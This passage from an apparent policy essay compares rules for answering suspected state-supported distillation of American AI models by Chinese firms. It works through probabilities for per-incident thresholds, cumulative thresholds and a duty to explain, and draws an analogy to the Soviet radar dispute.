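The per-incident threshold permits no response because no single theft comes near the eight weeks it requires, so on average six state-supported thefts go unanswered. The cumulative threshold permits a response after the ninth report, when the expected total reaches 10.8 weeks. The duty to explain takes effect after the third report.

If the reports are independent, the cumulative threshold works well. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and there is an 83 percent chance that the real total is at least ten weeks.

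Now suppose the evidence of government support in all ten reports comes from one informant, who has a 60 percent chance of telling the truth. If the informant is lying, the government had no part in any of the reported leaks. The expected total is still 12 weeks, so the cumulative threshold permits a response. But a response would now have a 40 percent chance of punishing a government that kept its promise.

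| Rule | Ten independent reports | Ten reports from one informant |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold per incident | No response | No response |
| Cumulative threshold | Response, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that there was no violation | Response, with a 40% chance that there was no violation |
| Duty to explain | Explanation due after the third report | Explanation due after the third report |

A stricter cumulative rule could require 80 percent confidence that the real total is at least ten weeks. The independent reports would pass at 83 percent, and the informant's reports would fail at 60 percent. But the analysts could apply the rule correctly only if they knew which reports shared a source, and intelligence agencies often conceal their sources even from other parts of their own government.

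The duty to explain is more useful here because it can produce new evidence. Suppose a government that kept its promise could give an explanation that survives checking 80 percent of the time, and one that broke it could do so only 20 percent of the time. If the probability of a violation started at 60 percent, a good explanation would lower it to 27 percent and a failed one would raise it to 86 percent. One good explanation could discredit all ten reports if they came from a single informant, but if the reports were independent, investigators would have to check an explanation for each theft.

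The estimates of time saved could also share an error. If each theft actually saved half a week instead of two weeks, the expected total would be 3 weeks, far below the cumulative threshold, and more reports of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The duty to explain would be unaffected, because it depends on the number of suspected thefts and not on their estimated value. It would therefore also cover thefts that do almost no harm.

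A thief could adapt to any of these rules. The threshold per incident rewards splitting a large theft into small ones. If the cumulative threshold reset every January, a country could take nine weeks' worth in December and another nine a month later. A running total, like those used to catch slow thefts of plutonium, would prevent this. Under the duty to explain, a country could lie, as the Soviet Union did about its radar for six years. It could also swamp the other side with weak complaints, and China could draw on its existing accusations that American companies distill Chinese models.

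The accuser would also have to reveal enough evidence for the other side to answer. American officials refused to give Russia that much evidence about the 9M729 missile, and AI companies would fear teaching distillers how to avoid detection. The companies could give account details and dates, as Anthropic partly did, without explaining how they linked the accounts.

Despite these costs, the duty to explain suits small leaks best, because the main doubt about them is the government's role, and the same doubt arises in many reports. The duty would also give Beijing specific notice, so officials could not plausibly claim ignorance if the same companies continued. A separate threshold for each incident would still make sense for model weights, since a single theft of them could do serious harm.

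### How far the radar comparison goes

The radar dispute helps show how suspicion grows when the same evidence fits several explanations. A large radar can warn of missiles, direct interceptors or track satellites, and a long series of programming problems can come from a distiller or an ordinary customer. In both cases the accused gave explanations that were hard to believe. Katayev's 1986 note confirms that the Soviet explanation was false. No comparable Chinese document is public, so it is unclear whether the officials who call the American charges groundless believe that themselves.

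Finding some leaks also led people to suspect others they had not found, as the Reagan administration had said of Soviet violations in 1984. That suspicion is fair for distillation, because American companies know of routes they cannot monitor. But the leaks found so far give no reason to assume that every returning researcher carries secrets, or that Beijing planned the campaigns.

The comparison is misleading about remedies, because the AI leaks would be harder to undo. The radar stood in one place, where satellites could photograph it and members of Congress could walk through it. It had one owner, so Gorbachev could order its removal, and the Americans could check that it was gone. AI knowledge may already be in several companies' models and in the memories of people who have since changed jobs again. Xi could order the companies to stop taking more, but he could not return what they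 have learned or recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people around the world have downloaded.
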